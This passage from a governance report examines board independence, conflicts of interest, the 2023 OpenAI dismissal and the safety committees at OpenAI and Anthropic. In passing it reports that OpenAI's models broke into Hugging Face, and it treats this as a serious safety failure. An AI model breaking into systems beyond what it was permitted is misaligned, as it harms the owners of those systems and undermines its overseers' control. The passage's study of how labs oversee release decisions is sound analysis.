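All six also sit on the nine-member board of OpenAI Group, where they hold two-thirds of the votes. If these ties disqualified a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would count as independent, and the Group would fall well short of its required independent majority. OpenAI describes D'Angelo, Taylor and Ogunlesi as independent. That may be reasonable under stock exchange rules, but those rules don't require checking whether a director's other business would suffer if OpenAI held back a model.

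Some of these ties should worry the public more than others. Sierra and Poe depend on access to good models, so Taylor and D'Angelo have a fairly direct interest in frequent releases. Ogunlesi's firm gains if demand for data centers keeps growing. Nubank and BNY could keep operating with a competitor's model or an older one. Banks also answer to strict regulators and may prefer a reliable model to a slightly more capable one, but that preference would not necessarily lead them to guard against a rare catastrophe that harmed everyone.

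Kolter is not among the six, but he co-founded Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for weaknesses. This role gives him useful experience for the Safety and Security Committee, but also an interest in a market where AI labs are the obvious customers.

OpenAI's reasons for the July 2026 appointments were openly commercial in part. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said that the experience of the two bankers, Vélez and Vince, would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses. The announcement did not mention that Nubank and BNY were already OpenAI customers. OpenAI published it on July 21, the same day it disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI must have chosen the two directors before the public knew about the attack, and the board they joined immediately had a serious safety failure to examine.

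These appointments are a small test of Hermalin and Weisbach's model, in which a chief executive gets a friendlier board after success and a stricter one after failure. The order of the appointments fits the model. Vélez and Vince joined four months after OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, and Christiano, a public critic of the industry's safety practices, joined seven weeks after the company disclosed the attack. But OpenAI also had until late October to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, so it might have appointed someone like Christiano anyway.

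Class T directors can have customer relationships too. Anthropic has sold a life sciences version of its Claude models since 2025, and Narasimhan runs one of the world's largest drug companies. Anthropic emphasised that he shared its belief in AI's potential for medicine. He may therefore care a lot about getting new models to researchers quickly, whether or not his own company buys them.

Until October 2026, Stubbs advised Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, an Anthropic customer, on generative AI. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026), he had helped the faculty get access to several companies' models, including Claude. Less than three weeks after Harvard said he was giving up the role, Anthropic announced that he was joining the Trust. He still sits on the faculty's generative AI committee, so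 he might help evaluate a product of the company he oversees. Harvard's business is probably too small to matter much to Anthropic, and giving up the adviser's post reduced the overlap between his roles.

### Overseers who became executives

Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that he was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and planned to move to Stanford University in July. Instead, he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* (Constantin, 2026) links the appointment to the company's disputes with the US government over a Pentagon blacklist and export controls. Cuéllar's experience as a judge and in three presidential administrations suited him to the job.

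There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything Cuéllar did as a trustee. But he was one of only three trustees when Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board, so he had a substantial say in who would oversee the managers he later joined. Outsiders can't tell when he and the company began discussing the job or whether he recused himself from the Trust's decisions during the talks.

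Trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in Anthropic, but Cuéllar's move shows that they can take a well-paid job there later. Stock exchange rules have the same gap, since they let an independent director become an executive the next day. Da Lin argues that controlling shareholders can reward cooperative directors with later positions. That argument applies here even if nobody intends a reward, because trustees who know that a colleague got such a job may wonder whether they could too.

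Simo had made a similar move at OpenAI. She joined the board in March 2024 and became the executive in charge of applications in 2025, reporting to Altman. Seven people have left OpenAI's outside directorships, Anthropic's Class T seats or the Trust since the start of 2024, and two of them became executives of the company they had overseen.

A waiting period of a year or two would weaken this incentive. It would also keep the labs from hiring some good executives and might deter trustees who want the option of working at a lab later. Anthropic's trustees serve terms of only one year, so the wait might seem long to a candidate. But the Trust needs few members, and it could choose people who don't want to work at the company.

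### Kreps's empty seat

When Narasimhan joined Anthropic's board, the company announced that directors appointed by the Trust now formed a majority. That majority lasted a few months at most, until Kreps resigned in May 2026 after two years, leaving three Class T directors and three others. loops presumes, without offering evidence, that he had a conflict of interest. His seat was still vacant in early October, almost five months later.

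Nothing public suggests that Kreps left over safety, though Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that a resignation can be a warning at ordinary companies. The delay in replacing him is more troubling. The trustees had recently recruited directors, and they had good reason to hurry because the company was preparing for one of the largest share sales in history. Perhaps they struggled to find a candidate with the right skills and no conflicts. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trust also had two vacancies of its own before Stubbs joined. A body with three part-time members has few people to search for both directors and new trustees.

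The reasons for the other departures from the Trust are clearer. Matheny and Christiano left because of conflicts with other work, which is how a conflict rule should work. Bahl and Robinson praised Anthropic's leaders when they finished their terms. People who leave on good terms usually do, so their praise is weak evidence about whether they ever opposed management.

### Paul Christiano's path

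Christiano is the only person to have served on both OpenAI's nonprofit board and Anthropic's Trust. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement of his appointment described his earlier work at OpenAI and in government but omitted his time as a trustee at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

He has most of the ties that could compromise a safety-focused director. He is a former employee, a former housemate of a competitor's chief executive and a current government adviser. He also wrote research papers with Dario Amodei and others who now hold senior positions at the labs.

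Still, there is better evidence of his actual independence than of most directors'. He stated his concerns publicly before he had a vote. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes his view that the industry, including OpenAI, is not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level." Unlike most of the analysts in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, he had put a criticism on record, so it would embarrass him to approve a release without good evidence of safety.

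OpenAI also benefits from his reputation, because appointing a prominent critic after the Hugging Face attack could reassure regulators and employees even if he changed nothing. His influence will depend mostly on the Safety and Security Committee, where he has fewer colleagues to persuade than on the Foundation's full board.

### Co-option, expertise and tenure

Three figures summarise who held these seats at the end of October 2026. Technical expertise in AI risk means having done technical research on making AI systems safe or secure against misuse. Tenure covers only outside members and includes earlier service on OpenAI's nonprofit board.

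| Body | Members | Co-option | Technical expertise in AI risk | Median tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | 11 | 82% | 2 of 11 | 2.3 years |
| OpenAI Group board | 9 | 78% | 0 of 9 | 2.5 years |
| Anthropic's Class T directors | 3, with one seat vacant in early October | Not meaningful | 0 of 3 | About 8 months |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4, with one vacancy | Not meaningful | 0 of 4 | About 10 months |

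Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors (82%) count as co-opted, meaning they joined the board after Altman became chief executive in 2019. The other two are Altman himself and D'Angelo. The average in Coles and colleagues' sample was 47%. On the six-member board that dismissed Altman in 2023, only Toner (17%) was co-opted.

This fits the co-option studies, but the 82% figure exaggerates Altman's influence. He had been dismissed when negotiators settled on Taylor, and he was not a director when the board chose Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman. The other six co-opted directors, including Christiano, joined while he was both chief executive and a director. They make up 60% of the ten outside directors. The measure means little for Anthropic because a founder is still its chief executive.

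The expertise figures depend on how expertise is defined. Kolter and Christiano clearly qualify. Counting cybersecurity would add Nakasone and raise the Foundation's share to three of 11 and the Group's to one of nine. Toner would not have met the technical definition in 2023, although she knew far more about AI risk than most company directors. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and an inside director, did meet it, and he was one of the directors who dismissed Altman. By that definition, OpenAI's share was one in six before the crisis and is almost the same now.

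The number of OpenAI's outside directors who had done technical research on AI safety has risen from none of three to two of ten. At Anthropic's Trust, nobody with comparable technical experience has replaced Christiano, who was one of the first five trustees. Of Anthropic's six directors in early October 2026, only Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had done technical research on AI safety. The other five therefore depended on him, or on people who worked for him, to interpret the evidence about his own company's models.

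According to Anthropic's prospectus, the Trust is intended for people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in office when the company filed the prospectus covered national security, public policy and social enterprise well, but none had made a career in AI safety.

One benefit of the short tenures is that most people overseeing Anthropic have had little time to grow close to management. But they have also had little time to learn about the company, which Dario Amodei has run since 2021. A director who joined in February 2026 would not know from experience how cautiously Anthropic handled earlier models or what it promised about later ones.

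### Better governors or weaker judges of risk?

The change since 2023 has a favourable explanation. An AI lab with a few hundred employees could rely on directors who understood the research and shared its aims. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars also has to manage regulators, auditors, governments and public shareholders. People who have run large institutions know how to question a budget, replace an executive and insist on proper minutes. They may also be harder to intimidate. Bernanke and Hastings, for example, have money and reputations that don't depend on Anthropic's founders.

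Some of the newcomers have relevant experience with risk. Vince was chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, the kind of role that seemed to protect banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's study. Narasimhan has worked in an industry where companies must prove a product is safe before selling it. Stubbs has experience judging difficult technical evidence and helped show that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He would probably learn to assess a model's test results faster than a former finance chief would.

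Choosing people from outside the founders' circle also has advantages, because people who all know one another and read the same research may share blind spots. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field." That habit is useful in a trustee if it extends to questioning views widely held at Anthropic.

The less favourable explanation is that the labs have replaced people who worried about catastrophic AI with people who are good at running companies. Generalists can ask whether management followed its safety policy, but they may not notice that the policy omits an important danger. They may also find it hard to reject a chief executive's confident technical explanation.

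Directors who run other companies may be particularly reluctant to object, as Jiang and colleagues found in China. Five of the OpenAI Foundation's ten outside directors run companies of their own. These demanding jobs also leave them less time to study a safety case before a vote.

Expertise doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Bernanke was a leading scholar of the Great Depression, yet in March 2007 he said that the damage from risky mortgages seemed likely to be contained. Specialists in AI risk disagree widely about how dangerous current models are, so a company that appoints one to its board is also choosing among their views.

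The evidence favours a mix of technical specialists and directors with experience of running large organisations. OpenAI's Foundation comes closer to this than Anthropic's Trust and Class T directors do, because Kolter and Christiano can challenge technical claims and their colleagues have the management experience. However, neither Kolter nor Christiano has a vote on the Group's board, where most directors have commercial ties.

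The concern about weak knowledge of AI risk is harder to dismiss at Anthropic. Its trustees and Class T directors could compensate by hiring technical advisers who report to them rather than to management. They could also have used the 2026 vacancies to appoint an independent safety researcher. Anthropic quoted the Trust's chair as saying that the Trust's role was to appoint directors who would balance the company's commitments to stockholders and to its mission. That standard does not prioritize expertise in AI risk, and the Trust's board appointments so far have been consistent with it.

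## Case evidence: the OpenAI dismissal of 2023 and earlier disputes at Google

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit announced that it had dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board. This happened even though the nonprofit controlled the whole company at the time and no shareholder could overrule its board.

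Much of the detailed evidence comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, who claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury found that he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, DW reports. The court therefore never decided whether the former directors were right about Altman.

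Several witnesses also had a personal interest in the matter. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had lost their board seats and had their own conduct to defend.

### How the board shrank to six

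The board had nine members at the start of 2023. After Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left, three insiders and three outsiders remained. The insiders were Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chairman. The outsiders were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

According to *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, several directors wanted Zilis, who has children with Musk, to leave OpenAI's board. Brockman testified that he and Sutskever persuaded them she helped to manage Musk's frustrations with the company, and this was part of why she stayed as long as she did.

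The remaining directors could not agree on replacements. Heath (2026) reports in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* that they considered the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks, Jacob Steinhardt, Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who eventually joined the board in 2026. Toner testified that Altman stalled and mostly proposed people from commercial start-ups. A company growing as fast as OpenAI could reasonably want directors with business experience. But the board was split evenly between insiders and outsiders, so a seventh director might also have cast the deciding vote in any dispute about Altman himself. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model, a board gives a successful chief executive some of what she wants, but OpenAI's outside directors held out and the seats stayed empty.

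Altman and Brockman also tried to remove an outside director, D'Angelo. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because D'Angelo's company, Quora, had launched a chatbot. Toner testified that the board had already agreed that directors could not be closely involved with a company that trained its own frontier models. Quora only used other companies' models. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started to oversee the company more actively. Brockman said that D'Angelo's position as both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside the company. D'Angelo did have a conflict, but it seems unlikely to have been the whole reason, since Altman later served with several directors who had business ties to OpenAI.

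Toner was the next target. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he supported removing her. Brockman also favoured removing her. If she had left, the insiders would have held three of the five remaining seats.

Heath also quotes Toner's account of how Altman proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's presidential campaign while he still expected Hurd to return to the board. Altman dropped the idea after the three outside directors objected. Stock exchange rules on independence might not have covered such a gift, because the money would have come from the chief executive rather than the company.

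Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says it was not feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam." The departures of early 2023 created that majority by accident. This fits Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, in which directors keep their doubts to themselves until they expect enough colleagues to join them.

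### What the directors say they were not told

McCauley agreed under questioning that six matters had contributed to the dismissal. Three of them concerned a safety board that OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft to review new models. In her account, Altman

- delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to OpenAI's board;
- did not tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022;
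- told them that the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4;
- did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without that board's review;
- wrongly said the legal department had told him that a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need such a review; and
- falsely claimed McCauley had said that Toner should leave the board.

The strongest evidence concerns the launch of ChatGPT. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), a running report of the trial, Toner learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, and Zilis testified that the entire board had expressed extreme concern about not being told in advance. Musk's lawyers represented Zilis, but she was hardly an ally of the directors who dismissed Altman, since she sent him a sympathetic message afterwards. In Altman's defence, OpenAI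 had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so management may not have realised how much the launch would matter.

The claim about GPT-4 Turbo is much weaker. It rested on screenshots that Sutskever had passed on from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He said in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had opposed one. He had never asked Jason Kwon, the executive whose advice Altman had supposedly misreported.

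The outside directors also complained about OpenAI's startup fund, which invests in young AI companies. They learned that Altman owned the fund only after D'Angelo heard other investors question its structure at a dinner and emailed the board. Until then, Altman had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He testified that he owned the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received money from it (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Even if that is right, the directors needed to know about the arrangement to judge whether it created a conflict.

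Toner said she was not surprised to hear about ChatGPT so late, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things." In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive shares less with the board because it has become strict. The record fits that account only partly. D'Angelo did become more engaged after he saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, a few months before the ChatGPT launch, but Toner described a board that had known too little for years. A young company with no settled routine for reporting to its directors could also leave them uninformed. In either case, the directors had no staff or testers of their own to tell them what management left out.

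### The memo and the vote

According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his own worries about Altman. The outside directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, in a self-deleting email. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

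Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, who had raised complaints before. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022 in which she objected to constant panic, shifting priorities and Altman's habit of going around her. She apparently gave it to Altman himself. At the trial she added that he told different people opposite things, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026).

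Sutskever did little to check what Murati told him. The memo alleged that Y Combinator, the start-up programme Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. The memo also suggested several people for the board to interview, but Sutskever could not recall the directors discussing this. The agreement of four directors is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The outside directors had their own experience of the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund, but they relied heavily on one colleague for information about how Altman treated his executives.

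According to Field, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive on November 16, a day before the announcement. The four also removed Brockman from the board. They wanted him to stay at the company, but he quit in protest. In the explanation published by OpenAI (2023), the board said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors and had hindered their work, but it gave no examples.

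The announcement described a "deliberative review process," but Toner testified that the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers, according to a summary elsewhere in Field and Lopatto's (2026) running report.

### How the directors lost

The directors kept their legal majority throughout. After Altman and Brockman left, the board had four members, and when Sutskever changed his mind, the other three could still outvote him. But they could not find anyone to run the company on their terms.

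Murati held the interim post for two days. She told the board she did not want it unless the directors could "legitimize" their decision, and she exchanged messages that weekend with Altman and with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, about bringing Altman back. Toner complained that Murati never told her team how much her own concerns had influenced the board. Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, Toner said, and "didn't realize that she was the wind." The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. Shear then threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

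OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her answer had a legal basis, since a charity's directors owe loyalty to its purpose, not its survival. But it is unlikely to have reassured employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

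The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Dario Amodei chief executive. Sutskever recalled a call that weekend in which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. Toner called it "an option worth considering" among difficult ones. OpenAI's lawyer used the episode to highlight Toner's links to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, her former boss and Daniela Amodei's husband. There is no evidence that those links caused the dismissal, but they made the merger idea look partisan, and a director without them could have proposed it more credibly.

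Microsoft, whose promised investment in OpenAI came to $13 billion, said late on Sunday, November 19, that it was putting Altman and Brockman in charge of a new research team of its own. Nadella was also willing to hire everyone else at OpenAI. He testified that he had worried they would start a competitor instead. Fortune (2023) reported that about 700 OpenAI employees signed a letter on Monday threatening to leave. The number soon passed 750, nearly the whole company. Murati was the first to sign, and Sutskever also signed.

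The employees had a lot of money at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended the sale. Microsoft could have compensated them for the loss. In messages that Heath describes, Lightcap estimated that compensating employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's.

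Money was probably not the only motive. In the letter, employees attacked the board's conduct, and the directors had given them little reason to think the dismissal was necessary. Some people may also have signed because nearly all their colleagues had. We can't infer motives from the signatures, because an employee who cared only about the mission and one who cared only about the share sale might both have signed.

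Microsoft's offer made the threat credible because OpenAI's researchers could have continued much of their work there. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, Microsoft had rights to all of OpenAI's technology short of artificial general intelligence. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of an almost empty company while the same people built similar models at Microsoft, which had no duty to put OpenAI's mission first. Giving in may therefore have been the better choice even for a director who cared only about safety.

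Sutskever said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI "would be destroyed." He was one of its largest shareholders, with about $4 billion in vested shares, but testified that he had not been worried about losing them. He had voted for the dismissal despite that stake, so a financial interest in the company does not always deter a director from challenging its management.

### The terms of Altman's return

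The two sides agreed on November 21 that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with Larry Summers. OpenAI announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer on the board and that an independent committee would oversee a review of what had happened.

Altman made concessions too. Neither he nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and Altman accepted an investigation that could have gone against him. Shear said the agreement was the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved." But the employees and Microsoft had shown future directors that they could reverse the board's most important decision.

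Taylor was a compromise candidate who already knew Altman. McCauley testified that Altman had suggested Taylor for the board months earlier, and that D'Angelo had interviewed him. She recalled that Taylor himself had raised the problem that he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him, but she was unsure of the details. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

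Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the court she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI broke up her team in 2024.

### Altman's account and the law firm's review

Altman testified that the dismissal shocked him. The directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid, and they refused to elaborate. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop. He was angry and considered a quieter research job at Microsoft, but said he returned because he cared about the mission and the people. He told the jury he believed he was honest and trustworthy, and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board.

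Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. It also found that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry, advance warning to important partners or a chance for Altman to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems within management and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

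The review also found that the dismissal was not caused by concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This seems to conflict with McCauley's list, half of which concerns safety reviews. Both accounts can be true if the directors thought Altman had misled them about whether OpenAI was following its safety procedures, but did not think a particular model was dangerous. Toner had already said in December 2023 that the issue was a lack of trust, not AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). Still, the distinction between trust and safety matters less than it first appears, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they hear about safety reviews.

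David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk, made a similar point. Asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and falsely said that none was required, he answered that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer depended on that allegation about Altman, which Sutskever had been unable to confirm. Musk's side had paid Schizer between $300,000 and $375,000 by then.

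OpenAI never published WilmerHale's full report, so outsiders can't tell what evidence the firm found for or against each allegation. Taylor told reporters that the firm had found the old board "acted in good faith," according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). A cover-up designed to help Altman would probably not have included that finding, or the finding that the board's statement was accurate. But the two directors who commissioned the review owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back, and Taylor had known him for years. Under the standard Strine applied to the Stanford professors in the Oracle case, a judge might have doubted that Taylor could investigate Altman impartially.

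### Why the dismissal failed

A lack of information explains why the directors wanted to act and partly explains why they acted badly. They had no regular way to learn about disputes among executives or missed safety reviews, so they had to rely on Sutskever and Murati. A lack of information explains the reversal less well. By the end of the weekend, the directors had talked with the executives for days, and Murati told Altman that the directors were still convinced. They knew enough to satisfy themselves but had not gathered evidence that would persuade anyone else.

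Poor execution hurt the directors. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced." A stronger plan would have included a written case that employees could read, an interim chief executive who had agreed to defend it, and a conversation with Microsoft before the announcement. But each step would have increased the risk that Altman found out, and he could then have rallied support or tried again to change the board's membership, as he had with D'Angelo. The directors may have sacrificed too much preparation for secrecy.

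There was personal conflict as well. Toner knew that colleagues wanted her off the board. Sutskever complained in his memo that Altman had undermined him and set Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, against him. But D'Angelo and McCauley had no known rivalry of this kind with Altman, and Murati's criticisms were a year old. Personal grievances may have influenced when the directors acted and how harshly, but they leave much of the complaint unexplained.

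Employees' threat to leave best explains why a lawful decision lasted only five days. Employees and Microsoft controlled the skills, money and computing power that the nonprofit needed, while the directors had only legal authority. A better process might have weakened the threat by keeping more employees on the board's side, but nobody can know whether that would have been enough for the decision to stand.

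The same threat might be less powerful today. In 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, about ten times its valuation in the 2023 share sale. If employees still own a similar proportion of the company, a rival would need something like $250 billion to compensate them. OpenAI also now has thousands of employees, who would find it harder to act together. But small groups of senior researchers can still leave easily, and might do the most damage.

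Delaying a model is also much less likely to provoke a revolt than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees might grumble about a month's delay, but few would resign over it. The directors' defeat in 2023 is therefore weaker evidence about OpenAI's current safety committee, whose main power is to hold back releases, than about a board's ability to replace its chief executive.

### DeepMind's ethics board

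Google had its own disputes over outside control of AI, but none reached a vote. When it bought the London lab DeepMind in January 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board. Google never published the names of the board's members or any of its decisions. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that a written agreement gave this board ultimate control over any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created.

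DeepMind's leaders also spent years trying to win more legal independence from Google. One idea was a nonprofit-like structure, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A council made up mostly of senior Google executives reviewed DeepMind's work. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which tied the lab more closely to Google's products.

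DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company. Afterwards Google owned the shares and covered losses that reached hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so it had little need to give up control. OpenAI's nonprofit also came to depend on a large technology company for money, but it kept its legal authority. Its directors could therefore at least dismiss Altman, and Microsoft and the employees had to bargain with them to get him back. The people who wanted DeepMind to be independent had no comparable leverage.

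The secrecy makes it hard to judge the ethics board, which might have given useful advice in private. But a board whose members and decisions are unknown can't put public pressure on management the way outvoted directors in China did.

### Google's outside council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. They were to meet four times that year and advise on questions such as facial recognition. Google chose all the members, and the council could not block a product.

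Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. One of the academics, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council before it had met, saying the council could not function as intended "in the current environment."

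Google employees also defeated an oversight body, but for a different reason. They objected to the views, not the independence, of a council member management had picked, whereas OpenAI's employees were defending their chief executive against the board. Both groups succeeded because their company needed them. Google could also give in easily, because the council existed only as long as management wanted it and had no legal rights to defend. The OpenAI Foundation's directors are much better protected against removal by management.

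The council's collapse also shows a problem with choosing overseers to represent a range of political views. Google presumably wanted members whom both parties in Washington would take seriously, but employees treated the seat as an endorsement of the person who held it. A lab that recruits former officials today could meet the same objection, though a body whose members had secure seats would survive more than nine days of protest.

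### What a single case can prove

The OpenAI dismissal shows that directors of a frontier lab will sometimes oppose a successful chief executive, and that they can fail even when the law is on their side. Three of the four directors who voted against Altman were formally independent, and none of those three held shares in the company.

The case can't show how often either outcome will happen. A missing explanation, an unprepared interim chief executive, a pending share sale and a rich partner ready to hire everyone coincided within one week. To separate their effects, a researcher would need other dismissals that lacked some of these conditions, and no other frontier lab has had one.

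Well-known cases are also unrepresentative, because the public hears about a boardroom dispute when it gets out of control and seldom when directors quietly persuade a chief executive to change a plan or leave. Some of the chief executives in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's Israeli study were quietly persuaded to leave, and similar conversations may have taken place at Google or Anthropic without becoming public.

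Detailed testimony can still rule out some explanations. Sutskever's deposition makes it hard to argue that the directors simply panicked, because he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. The WilmerHale summary and Toner's statements make it equally hard to argue that they had discovered a dangerous model. But the witnesses were recalling events from up to four years earlier, often in answer to lawyers' questions designed to help one side. Their accounts deserve the most weight where they conceded something against their own interests, as when Sutskever admitted that he had relied on secondhand information.

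## Committee records: what safety oversight bodies have done since 2024

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after Altman returned as chief executive. To judge whether the committee and its counterparts at Anthropic have made a difference, outsiders would need to know which powers they used, what information they had and what changed because of them. The companies have disclosed a little about the powers, less about the information, and almost nothing that would link a change in a model or policy to a particular overseer.

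### From advisory panel to oversight committee

OpenAI announced the committee on May 28, 2024, shortly after it began training a new frontier model. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Altman could therefore help write advice about projects he ran and then, as a board member, help decide whether to accept it. The committee's first task was a 90-day review of OpenAI's safety processes.

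Five senior employees also sat on the committee, including the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. They knew the models well, but they worked for Altman. OpenAI promised to consult outside specialists, such as the former US cybersecurity official Rob Joyce. Paul Nakasone joined the committee in June.

In September 2024, after the review, OpenAI turned the panel into an oversight committee of outside directors. Altman and Taylor left the panel. Zico Kolter, who had joined the board the month before, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. A year later, the agreements with California and Delaware made it much harder for OpenAI to take that power away.

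The reform removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but the committee lost the employees who understood the tests. Kolter was the only remaining member who had done technical research on AI. The committee therefore depended more on what management chose to include in the briefings it gave, even though the committee could now overrule management more credibly.

Some conflicts of interest also remained. D'Angelo owns shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Cerebras signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the October 2025 agreements.

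### Two formal requests for delay

Kolter gave the most detailed public account of the committee's work on May 12, 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models." He said the committee had many other times asked for information or data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said the committee met no pushback when it used its authority.

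His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee examines at least some models before release, instead of waiting for someone to raise a problem. The committee also seems able to delay a model's release until it gets the data it wants. This is close to the rule in the earlier worked example, where a board approves no model until it has seen the full test results.

Kolter was under oath, but he had an interest in showing that his committee did its job. His account also helped OpenAI, which Musk had accused of abandoning its charitable mission. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, why or for how long, or whether the company changed them in the meantime. A formal delay could mean a two-day wait for missing paperwork or a two-month wait for retraining.

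Between the reform and the trial, OpenAI released at least ten major language models, from o1 to GPT-5.3-Codex, and many smaller versions and products. The committee's two formal requests for delay covered one in six models if it reviewed only a dozen, or one in 20 if it reviewed 40. Either rate is higher than that of the Israeli boards in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study, which rejected about one proposal in 40, wholly or partly. However, asking for a delay is milder than rejecting a proposal. Those boards asked for further information on 8% of issues, so by that comparison the committee may not be unusually strict.

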